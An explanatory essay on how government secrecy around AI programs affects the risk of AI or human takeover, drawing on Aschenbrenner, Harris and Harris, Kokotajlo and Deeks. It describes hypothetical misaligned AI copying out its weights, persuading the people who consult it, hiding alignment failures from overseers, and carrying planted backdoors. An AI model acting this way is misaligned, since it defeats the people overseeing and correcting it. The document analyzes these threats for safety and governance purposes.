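# Secrecy in government AI programs: containment of a misaligned AI and concentration of authority

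## What is kept secret in a government AI program, and how

Governments run advanced AI models on classified computer networks and apply the same secrecy to this work as to weapons and espionage. That secrecy could make an AI-caused catastrophe more or less likely, and there are serious arguments for both views.

Suppose a government keeps a powerful AI on a network with no link to the internet, and only five officials may consult it. The AI can answer their questions, but it cannot send an email, rent a server or copy itself abroad. The five act on its answers when they write budgets, choose military targets and appoint people. Hardly anyone else knows that the system exists, let alone how good its advice is. This secrecy would make it harder to detect the AI bending its advice toward a goal of its own, and harder to stop the five from using it to keep themselves in office.

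A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its makers and overseers did not intend. In a takeover, an AI (an AI takeover) or a few people using one (a human takeover) gain lasting control of a state or the world. The same system could be involved in either, but the five officials would lose their power along with everyone else in an AI takeover and gain control in a human one. A channel is any path by which an AI can affect the world, such as a network link or a tool. A human channel is a person through whom it does so, such as someone who acts on its advice. In the example, the government has cut the network links but left five human channels open.

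Secrecy affects takeover risk in two ways. It lowers the risk by giving an AI fewer ways to act on the outside world (the containment effect), and it raises the risk by leaving judgment and authority over the AI to fewer, less visible people (the concentration effect). A single rule can have both effects.

A secret AI program's cleared circle consists of the people who know enough about the program to judge or direct it. Here, those are the five officials and perhaps a few engineers who maintain the system and read its logs. Much depends on whether the circle also includes an independent observer, who can see enough of the program to notice a fault and does not answer to its leaders. Much also depends on how easily the circle could fall into capture, where people in authority act for an AI's aims, knowingly or not.

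### Air gaps, compartments and restricted deployment

Three practices tend to travel together under the word "secrecy", though a government can adopt any of them without the others.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks, so staff carry data in and out by hand. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the kind of building that usually goes with it: thick concrete walls, armed guards, zones where phones and USB drives are banned, and work split between laboratories so that few people can enter more than one. An air gap protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model. It also keeps the AI off the internet, but it doesn't limit the number of users. An isolated network may join many sites and thousands of terminals, and an AI on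 it could reach all of them without an outside connection. A "classified network" is one the government has approved for secret data, and it may still be connected to other networks.

A compartment is a body of secret information open only to named people, whatever clearance others hold. The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, in rising order of the damage that disclosure could do. A top secret clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible for access, and it does not open every top secret file. Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classified information, also requires the person to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to need to know the particular information.

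For ordinary classified material, the order requires agencies to make it as accessible as possible to people who meet those conditions. Special access programs are the exception. Unless the President authorizes otherwise, only six officials or their principal deputies may create one: the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, and the secretaries of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". Those people are "read in", meaning formally admitted to the program.

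The order leaves little room for outside inspection. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system, has a right to access special access programs, but an agency head can limit that right to the office's director and one employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. The agency head or principal deputy, the same rank of official who set the program up, must review each year whether it still deserves its status.

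Restricted deployment means limiting who may use a model and what the model may access or control. Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, worked under tight limits on the Pentagon's classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says it was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few controlled places, with no connection to "effectors", the systems that can launch a weapon or otherwise act. It could therefore influence the outside world only through the people who read its output. That influence can still be large. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reports that the military used such models to analyze targets in Iran, among other tasks.

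### Who in Congress learns of a special access program

The Federation of American Scientists describes three levels of secrecy for Pentagon special access programs. The government may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is classified. A waived program is more sensitive still, and the Pentagon may leave it out of its normal reporting to Congress. The Pentagon can divide any of these programs into compartments, sub-compartments and projects, so a person with access to a program may still know only part of it.

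Under section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees and the defense subcommittees on appropriations. The Secretary of Defense may waive the requirement to include certain information in reports to these committees if the Secretary finds that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information, and the reason for the waiver, only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such people among the 535 members of Congress. The U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017), a policy directive, also allows access for the committees' staff directors and the leaders of the intelligence committees, and lets the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense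 approve others.

A parallel law covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. The law sets the same 30-day wait, but the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* allows the agency's Administrator to waive it case by case and inform only the chairs and senior minority members.

Section 119 prescribes an annual report with a brief description of each program, its milestones and its costs, but the duty to file annual reports ended on December 31, 2021, according to an editorial note in the code. The section does not require evidence that a system behaves as its makers intended. It applies only to special access programs, so an AI model on an ordinary secret network does not trigger the 30-day notice, however powerful it is.

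### Four different secrets

A government that "keeps an AI secret" may be hiding the weights, what the system can do, how people use it, or who decides.

Keeping a model's weights secret guards against theft and against an AI that copies itself out. Commercial AI companies ordinarily keep the weights of their best models secret but publish test results and terms of use. The reverse happens when the military uses an open model on a classified network, because anybody can download the weights but the military's questions to the model stay secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying in May 2026 that the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks included open-source ones.

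A system's capabilities are a separate secret, which covers test results, known faults and any safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe to use in a stated way). The government may use a model before the public has access to it. In the same article, Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was not publicly available at the time and was reputedly strong at cyberwarfare.

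How people use a system is often the hardest thing for outsiders to learn. The Intercept, an American news outlet, had to sue to get more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that many of the pages were heavily redacted and that only OpenAI's contract reflected a deployment on classified networks. If the existence of a record is itself classified, the executive order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists.

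Accounts of how a government AI program is used can conflict even when the program is unclassified. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced in May 2026 that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months on GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform. In September, an official with access to the platform told a reporter, "I can't build agents" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department and the official may have meant different tools or permissions. Because the platform has over 1.3 million users, a reporter can find someone to ask. If the program had been a compartment of forty people, outsiders would have heard neither account.

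The remaining category is authority, which covers who may consult the system, who approves acting on its advice, who can switch it off, and how many people must agree before a decision takes effect (the quorum). One dispute over authority, about who may refuse a use, became public. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon answered that its software must be available for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent reported that the two sides were still in court in September 2026. The Pentagon's later agreements with other companies are for "lawful operational use", which seems to leave the department's own lawyers to judge, at least at first, what qualifies. Companies still have some say, however. Scientific American reported that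 OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its own deal after a public and internal backlash.

Secrecy affects the risk differently depending on what is hidden. Locking up the weights barely limits what outsiders can learn about how the system behaves. Hiding the names and powers of the people who make decisions doesn't close any of the AI's communication channels, because the AI can reach those people whether or not outsiders know who they are.

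### What the public knows at the end of 2026

The Pentagon's agreements of May 1, 2026 with eight companies are the broadest documented case. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow their AI to run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon uses impact levels to grade computing services by how sensitive their data is. Level 6 covers classified data up to secret. Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon did not disclose deployment dates or dollar amounts, and some of the companies had yet to finish their contracts.

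By September, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. In Vincent's report, he also described how military users of Maven, a Palantir software system, were taking to ChatGPT and Grok.

In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, describes a plan to bring GenAI.mil to Levels 6 and 7 and to make more models available to anyone with the department's standard identity card, including service members, civilians and contractors. If the Pentagon carries this out, its isolated networks will have a very large number of users rather than a handful of officials. A small cleared group is more likely to exist in a special access program, where the public would not see it.

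The Los Alamos deployment more closely resembles a contained machine. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, that the supercomputer had moved to a classified network, and that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia shared it for national security work, including research on how plutonium ages.

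How the weights got there is less well documented. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes the passage. The laboratory and OpenAI have both confirmed the deployment, but neither announcement mentions briefcases, so that detail rests on Keating's reporting. By his account, the weights arrived about three months before Venado joined the secure network. That move cut off some ongoing scientific projects, which is one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers. After the handover, OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review selected uses and advise on safety under the January agreement.

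Classified use of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, is therefore documented, and so are arrangements for classified testing. The White House finished a framework for evaluating models in August 2026 and would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials were also working with companies that month on secret safety measures after models had broken out of their confines, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

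No public evidence documents a secret government project to train a frontier model. The closest are plans that officials have discussed or published. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed a report that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the models had read such data but not trained on it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) publicly proposes "frontier-class AI models" built partly on weapons-test data. The Genesis Mission, which American officials compare to the Manhattan Project, is a public science program. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), it does not aim to train a bigger chatbot, and the Department of Energy picked its 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy and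 new materials.

The absence of evidence counts a fair amount against the existence of a secret government program to train a model from scratch, since the chips, electricity and specialists would be hard to hide. Adapting a model whose weights a company has already delivered takes far fewer resources, and an unacknowledged program to do that could exist today without any public trace.

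## The case that secrecy contains a misaligned AI

People who regard secrecy as a safety measure argue that a misaligned AI in a data center can calculate and write, but would need more than that to take over. It would need copies of itself elsewhere, because staff can switch off the machine it runs on. It would also need computing power to run those copies, money for whatever it can't seize, allies to act for it, and control of machines that do things in the physical world. Nearly all of this lies outside the data center, and the AI can reach it only through channels to the outside. If the government closes most of those channels and monitors the rest, a takeover becomes harder, even if the AI is already working toward one and nobody has noticed.

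Many safety methods depend on someone understanding the AI, but isolating it with an air gap works the same way whether or not staff have judged the AI's aims correctly. *Guillotine* (2025), a paper on isolating malicious AIs, describes the tools for interpreting a model's inner workings as fragile. Minor changes in a prompt's wording can change how a model behaves, and the reasoning a model writes out may differ from the process that produced its answer.

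### What each practice makes harder

An air gap, compartments and restricted deployment cut off different things.

| What the AI needs | Air gap | Compartments | Restricted deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies elsewhere | Removes the network route out | Leave fewer people who could carry a copy out | Can deny the AI access to its own weights |
| Computing power | Puts outside machines out of reach | Little effect | Caps the machines it may use inside |
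| Money | Removes online access to banks and markets | Little effect | Withholds authority over payments |
| Allies | Prevents direct contact with the public and with outside AIs | Leave few people to recruit | Limits who may consult it, and about what |
| Control of machines | Puts machines on other networks out of reach | Little effect | Withholds links to weapons and equipment on its own network |

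The air gap is most effective at preventing copying. The weights of a frontier model are a very large file, and without a network link somebody has to carry it past the guards. The gap also keeps the AI away from other people's computers, which an escaped AI would need. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a prototype computer virus by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. The virus uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' own processors to work out how to infect more. It needs suitable machines to spread, and on an isolated network it can reach only the machines on that network.

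A military network can be cut off from the internet and still carry orders to weapons. An air gap doesn't protect those weapons from an AI inside the network, so restricted deployment also has to limit what the AI can control there. The Pentagon did this when it gave Claude no connection to effectors on its classified networks.

Compartments do little to keep a misaligned AI away from machines, but they make it harder for the AI to recruit people. An AI that anyone can talk to has millions of possible allies and may need only a few. A compartment can limit the AI to forty people, few enough for a government to vet and watch. Some people must always have contact with the AI, since it is useless if nobody consults it. Compartments can also keep information from the AI. If the plans for monitoring it never reach its network, it has to guess which actions would expose it.

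All these barriers matter more because an AI that has already spread may be impossible to contain. In an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organization, participants faced a large cyberattack that might have been the work of a rogue AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that many participants thought current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because the AI had spread through so many systems.

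Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote that report, examined the remedies in a separate RAND paper in November 2025. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Measures drastic enough to slow it would badly disrupt society, and they would not be fully effective because the internet has too many redundant routes. A specialized AI built to hunt the rogue one remains speculative and could itself get out of control. An exercise and a preliminary analysis that share an author are thin evidence about an event that has never happened. Still, both support spending on barriers before an escape, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare containment measures and that governments help protect model weights.

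### From boxed oracles to a government project

The idea of confining an AI, or "boxing" it, is older than today's language models. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then researchers at Oxford, published *Thinking inside the box*, about an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. They chose this narrow design because the general problem of making a superintelligent system safe when its goals may be flawed had proved much harder than expected. They reviewed and criticized various methods of control and found that even an oracle poses considerable challenges. The five officials' AI, which answers questions but cannot send an email, is an oracle.

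Boxing was a proposal for controlling an AI, and it did not have to involve spies or state secrets. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) proposed a national policy based on connecting AI control with state secrecy. He had worked at OpenAI, which fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he criticized its security in an internal memo. According to Fortune (2025), he published the 165-page essay himself in June 2024 and now runs a hedge fund.

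He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he imagines a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location, probably under something like a defense contract with the AI companies. His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that such a project will happen whether or not people like it. He also argues that it should happen, and that security alone would be reason enough.

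Aschenbrenner makes the safety argument in another chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*. He expects some attempts to align advanced AI to fail, and wants those failures to be survivable. An air-gapped computing cluster is his first layer of defense against an AI that tries to copy itself out or do damage in the world. He adds hardware encryption and a requirement that several people approve sensitive actions, so that an AI could not get its weights out by fooling or persuading one person. Other AI models would monitor the AI's outputs, code and network activity. Developers could also remove dangerous knowledge, such as biology and chemistry, from its training.

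He thinks none of this is foolproof, and that a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than humans) could probably get around almost any security scheme. The barriers provide a margin for error while developers align systems only somewhat smarter than people. Developers would then use those systems to help align the next ones, and relax the isolation only as their confidence grew. So the barriers have to hold for a limited period, against AIs that are not yet vastly superhuman, which is a much easier claim to defend than permanent containment.

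The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in its 2024 report, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with over 100 specialists to work out what such a project would take. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security. They agree with Aschenbrenner that a real superintelligence with goals of its own probably can't be contained for long. Before that stage, they argue, containment could stop a model from copying its weights out. It could also give early warning, because staff who caught a model trying would learn that the danger was real.

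That warning could be very valuable, because catching a model misbehaving would give officials better evidence than surveying researchers again. Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligent AI once someone built it. Typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 percent, which mostly shows how little anyone knew.

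Aschenbrenner wants secrecy for the model weights and the methods for making them, but he doesn't want to hide the project itself from elected officials. He notes that Congress and even the Vice President weren't told about the Manhattan Project, says the country probably shouldn't repeat this, and suggests Senate confirmation for the AI project's key officials.

### A stolen copy runs outside every barrier

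Secrecy also reduces the risk of an AI takeover by making the model's weights harder to steal. Aschenbrenner points out in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* that a thief who copies the weights gets the AI without its safety layers. Nobody at the original site can switch the copy off, and if the model is misaligned, it runs with only the precautions the thief chooses to take.

Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft just as AI becomes able to do AI research by itself. In his example, China could use the stolen model to automate its own research and catch up at once. An American lead of one or two years might leave time to investigate a warning sign, but if the theft cut that lead to one or two months, both countries would be under pressure to skip precautions. The theft would then make an AI takeover more likely in both countries.

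An intruder who can alter a model poses a different danger. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American AI weapon with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a rival planted by tampering with the training data. Such an AI would be misaligned from the start, and testers might find nothing wrong with it. Isolation and vetting protect the training process as well as the finished model.

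Harris and Harris report that, according to anonymous insiders at AI companies, nation-states regularly steal the weights of leading models. The public cases they cite are less dramatic, such as a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets and a Chinese hacking group that targeted OpenAI's staff with deceptive emails. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights from a private company if it made this its top priority, even after a crash program of private security. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability down to single digits. These informed guesses, from people who had seen some of the defenses, establish that the threat is serious, but the single-digit figure deserves little weight.

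A simple model, which requires no inside information, shows how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same small probability *p* of leaking the secret in a year, independently of the others. The probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the risk is about 4 percent with forty people and about 86 percent with two thousand. Real people don't leak independently, and vetting changes *p* as well as *n*, but giving more people access will still usually raise the risk.

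In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets. He thought that only dozens at a given company needed the details of a given breakthrough. Compartments are a way to limit access to the people who need it. They matter especially for methods, which a researcher can remember and explain in conversation. A rival who learns a method still has to train a model, but can then do so under its own rules.

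The same reasoning seems to favor one project over several. If five projects have comparable models, a thief needs to steal from only the worst guarded one. But Hadshar and Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), find it unclear whether centralizing would improve security. A single project would have more resources and fewer systems to defend, but not necessarily fewer components that could fail, and it might provoke larger attacks sooner. The government might also be able to protect several projects as well as it would protect one. The leak argument therefore supports small compartments more strongly than it supports a single national project, which might employ as many people as the companies it replaced.

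### Physical limits and layered barriers

The case so far assumes that barriers can hold against an AI that may be cleverer than the people who built the barriers. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), offer a reason to think that some could. Even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It can't perform more calculations than its hardware allows, extract information that a signal doesn't contain, or move objects without energy and time. They propose building safeguards on such limits the way engineers already build secure systems, by stating exactly what an attacker can do and what resources it would need to overcome each defense.

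In one worked example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed powers grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders add layers of protection by moving the keys offline, shielding the equipment against stray signals and adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

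The one-time pad is the clearest example of a limit that intelligence can't overcome. For any message of the right length, exactly one key would have produced the scrambled text that AIvan sees, and every key was equally likely. Seeing the scrambled text *c* therefore doesn't change the probability of any message *m*: P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). Without the key, no amount of intelligence would help AIvan work out the message. Most other encryption is less certain, because it depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

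Alice and Bob are keeping a secret from an AI, however, while a government with a boxed AI has to keep the AI from getting out. A similar limit does apply to copying the AI's weights out of a facility. *Guillotine* repeats a rumor that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has more than a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters come to 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to send if the facility's only outside link carried 1,000 bits a second. The same link could carry a page of text in under a minute, though, so a slow link protects the weights far better than it protects the people who read the AI's messages. To guard against an AI persuading someone to help it, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to authorize an action. They also argue that persuasion might fail and that the AI might be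 caught trying it.

Layered containment doesn't require any barrier to be perfect. Each layer forces an attacker to spend more time, computing power or energy, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker. If an AI has to get past five barriers, each with a 30 percent chance of exposing it, it gets through all five unnoticed about 17 percent of the time. That assumes the barriers are independent, but one mistaken belief about the AI's abilities could weaken several at once. Exposure also helps only if someone acts on it. Many of the company insiders Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their leaders would act on signs of deception, especially under pressure to release new capabilities.

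Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis that still needs to be formalized and tested. They have no experiment showing that a barrier would hold against a superintelligence. They are more hopeful about containing one than Aschenbrenner or Harris and Harris are, but the case for secrecy doesn't depend on that hope. It requires only that barriers slow and expose weaker systems for long enough to be useful, and the physical limits apply to those systems too.

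### Would officials keep a useful system isolated?

A barrier can't contain an AI once officials open it, and they will have reasons to. An isolated AI can't follow events as they happen, operate on an enemy's network or direct equipment in the field. Advocates of isolation anticipate this problem. Harris and Harris mention that a project might reduce containment so that its AI could support offensive cyber operations. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become part of military systems within a few years, because a country that held back would be defenseless against its rivals. Aschenbrenner asks about earlier promises of restraint, "remember when everyone was saying we wouldn't connect AI to the internet?"

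Proponents reply that governments already put up with slow and inconvenient work when they think a secret is important enough. People in secret programs leave their phones outside, work in guarded rooms and accept years of vetting. Los Alamos made a similar trade-off for AI when it moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, even though this hurt some scientific projects.

Aschenbrenner also argues that security which slows research by 10 percent may look foolish to a company racing others, but is worth it for the country. He thinks the country is better off moving at 90 percent of the speed and keeping its lead than moving at full speed and having every advance stolen. He also suggests keeping the most capable AIs in isolated research centers and deploying only their inventions, such as simpler weapons that people have more reason to trust.

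This reply is convincing for weights and research sites, but less so for an AI in daily military use. A bomb design keeps most of its value in a vault because few people ever need to consult it, whereas an AI becomes more useful with every system it connects to. Governments also accept the burdens of secrecy mainly to keep foreigners out. An official who connects the AI to another system on the same classified network may break no secrecy rule, but would still widen the AI's reach.

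Someone would have to defend containment for its own sake. A former senior intelligence executive suggested to Harris and Harris a kind of ombudsman for AI control, who would weigh the risks whenever the project increased an AI's capabilities or reduced its containment. Harris and Harris want the role to include at least one full-time technical expert with some authority over development and deployment and direct access to the project's leaders. But an expert who reports to those leaders is not an independent observer, and the leaders may be the people who most want the AI connected.

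## The case that secrecy concentrates authority in too few hands

The leaders of a secret program could overrule an ombudsman who works for them, and hardly anyone outside would know enough to object. Critics of secrecy worry that these leaders could mistakenly trust a misaligned AI, or use an obedient AI to take power for themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, set out both worries in its April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He had worked on forecasts of AI's future at OpenAI and resigned, partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He imagines a company's AGI project that the White House has quietly joined, but most of the essay applies equally to a project that a government runs itself.

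### How a small circle comes to trust the wrong AI

Kokotajlo argues that leaders of a project close to AGI would keep it quiet because they would expect a public backlash and fear that rivals would race harder or opponents at home would shut them down. Meanwhile, the AI would automate their research and help build more powerful successors. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it, and he predicted that leaders would try to keep AGI secret for longer. Secrecy would also get easier, because a project whose AIs do the research needs fewer people.

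Secrecy leaves few people to check the program's results. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest system could do. A few dozen people would have to align it and find out whether they had succeeded.

A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo lists some questions they would face. If the AI has behaved well so far, is it aligned or pretending? Should they rebuild it so that people can monitor its thinking, even if that takes months and makes it less capable? Should it obey the company or the government if the two disagree?

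He predicts that the most likely result is a broadly superhuman, misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. Staff can fix the alignment failures that stay visible, but other failures give the AI a reason to hide them, and one of these could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its overseers and has broad permissions. The overseers would also want to believe that they hadn't taken huge risks and that the methods they approved had worked.

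The early steps are plausible predictions about how organizations behave and don't depend on any special theory of AI. The last step is much more contestable, because hurried development must produce a failure that the AI conceals, and the small group must miss it. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in the argument, though he is more confident in it than in any particular policy.

### When the president already knows

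Kokotajlo thinks that telling the president about a secret AI project could weaken another safeguard, whistleblowing by employees. He asks what project leaders would do if they cared only about their own power. If they hid the project from the president, a whistleblower might alarm the White House into closing it. So they would go to the president first and ask for help in keeping a dangerous technology out of Chinese hands. The president would then regard an employee who later came forward as a traitor.

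The White House could then help the project prevent leaks, and suppress or discredit any that happened. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval. The president would also have trouble checking what the project's leaders told him. He would lack the expertise to judge a safety case, and every outside expert he brought in would be another person who could leak.

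This can happen even if the president has good motives, as long as he hears from the project before its critics and hears about it as a security problem. In a government-run program, the officials who would receive a complaint may be the ones who set the program up. Congress could in principle cut off the money, but if the Pentagon waives normal reporting, only eight members may know about the program.

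A reader's comment on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* questions whether openness would spread power. The reader argues that whoever sets the AI's goals holds the power, so informing the president would only move that power to the president. If the developers went public, the reader adds, the government could still take control, and no existing procedure can reliably turn the wishes of all humanity into goals for an AI. This is a serious objection to the idea that openness would prevent a human takeover. It is a weaker objection to the claim that openness would help people notice a misaligned AI, since outsiders can find a fault in an AI without being able to set its goals.

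### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger. He expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power and resources. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would hardly speed them up. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows. He had assumed that the way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to get it first, but he now believes that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

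In 2025 he still wanted to keep the weights away from terrorists, but he also wanted the public to learn what the systems could do and outside scientists to study them and criticize the safety case. Aschenbrenner also wanted to protect the weights, and both wanted people outside the project to know that it existed. They disagreed mainly about who should see the evidence on safety.

The disagreement has since widened. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on AI 2040, a new AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "Total Research Transparency" and accepts that this would give up the security of algorithmic secrets. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual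 property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Aschenbrenner wanted to use that lead for safety work. Kokotajlo's team wants the United States and China to open their research to each other so that neither feels pressed to race, which would make the lead less necessary. If China took the research and kept racing, Aschenbrenner would have been right that the United States needed secrecy to protect its lead.

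### Secret decisions made with opaque systems

Kokotajlo mostly describes a future project, but Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who was a White House lawyer in 2021 and 2022, describes a problem with AI that agencies already use. She calls it the "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and a 2025 book of the same name. Classification already hides national security decisions from outsiders. AI adds a second layer of opacity because a system's users and even its programmers generally can't see why it made a particular recommendation, so officials who rely on it can't fully explain their decisions.

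Courts rarely hear about secret operations, so government lawyers are often the main legal check on them. A lawyer can ask an official what she considered before she approved a strike. In the Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values*, Deeks explains that it is much harder to find out what factors an algorithm weighed. It's also hard to learn whether someone collected the training data illegally, especially if a contractor trained the system. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how a National Security Agency surveillance tool worked and misdescribed it to the court that supervises such surveillance. Deeks expects that as AI spreads, power will move from lawyers and policymakers to engineers, who build value judgments into a system when they choose which outcomes it should favor.

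Congress has trouble getting access to secret programs and understanding their technology. Legislators may not know whether an AI tool helped write an important intelligence report, or what role a weapon's autonomy played in civilian deaths. Patel (2025) points out in her book review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, that without this knowledge they may not know which incidents to investigate. She adds that the existing rules for notifying Congress are built around separate, identifiable events, such as a covert operation, whereas an AI system that supports commanders may run all day. The 30-day notice for a new special access program has the same limitation, because a few committees learn from it that a program is about to start, but not how its AI behaves a year later.

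Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and few know the technology well. Plaintiffs also have little evidence to show them. Guariglia (2026), who testified to the House for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that secrecy prevents plaintiffs and independent auditors from examining training data and algorithmic decision processes. The public might then not learn of the AI's mistakes.

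Inspectors inside the government have access that outsiders lack. But the offices that protect privacy and civil liberties have historically lacked the access and resources to do their job, Patel writes, and the current administration has been cutting oversight staff. Even an inspector with every file might find the AI's recommendation and the official's signature, but not why the AI made the recommendation or why the official approved it.

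Normally, a court or committee may catch what a lawyer missed. The double black box weakens all of these checks for the same reasons, so adding another overseer with the same limited view may not help much.

Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials. Her example is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. If more officials and members of Congress had known the truth, she argues, Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to fight in Vietnam. With AI, the informed group is even smaller, because some officials with access may not understand the technology. Officials at various levels freely admitted to staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, that they did not understand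 basic AI concepts. If forty people were cleared to know about a program, only three or four of them might be able to judge the system.

Deeks is writing about unlawful strikes, improper surveillance and bad policy, so applying her diagnosis to takeover is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Slanted advice from a misaligned AI would look like an ordinary error to a lawyer or a committee, and people who can't trace ordinary errors would probably miss it. In a lecture that Carnegie Mellon University reported, Deeks also described oversight by Congress and the courts as reactive. That weakness is much more serious in a takeover. Reactive oversight can punish an illegal search after the fact, but after a takeover there may be nobody left with the power to reverse it.

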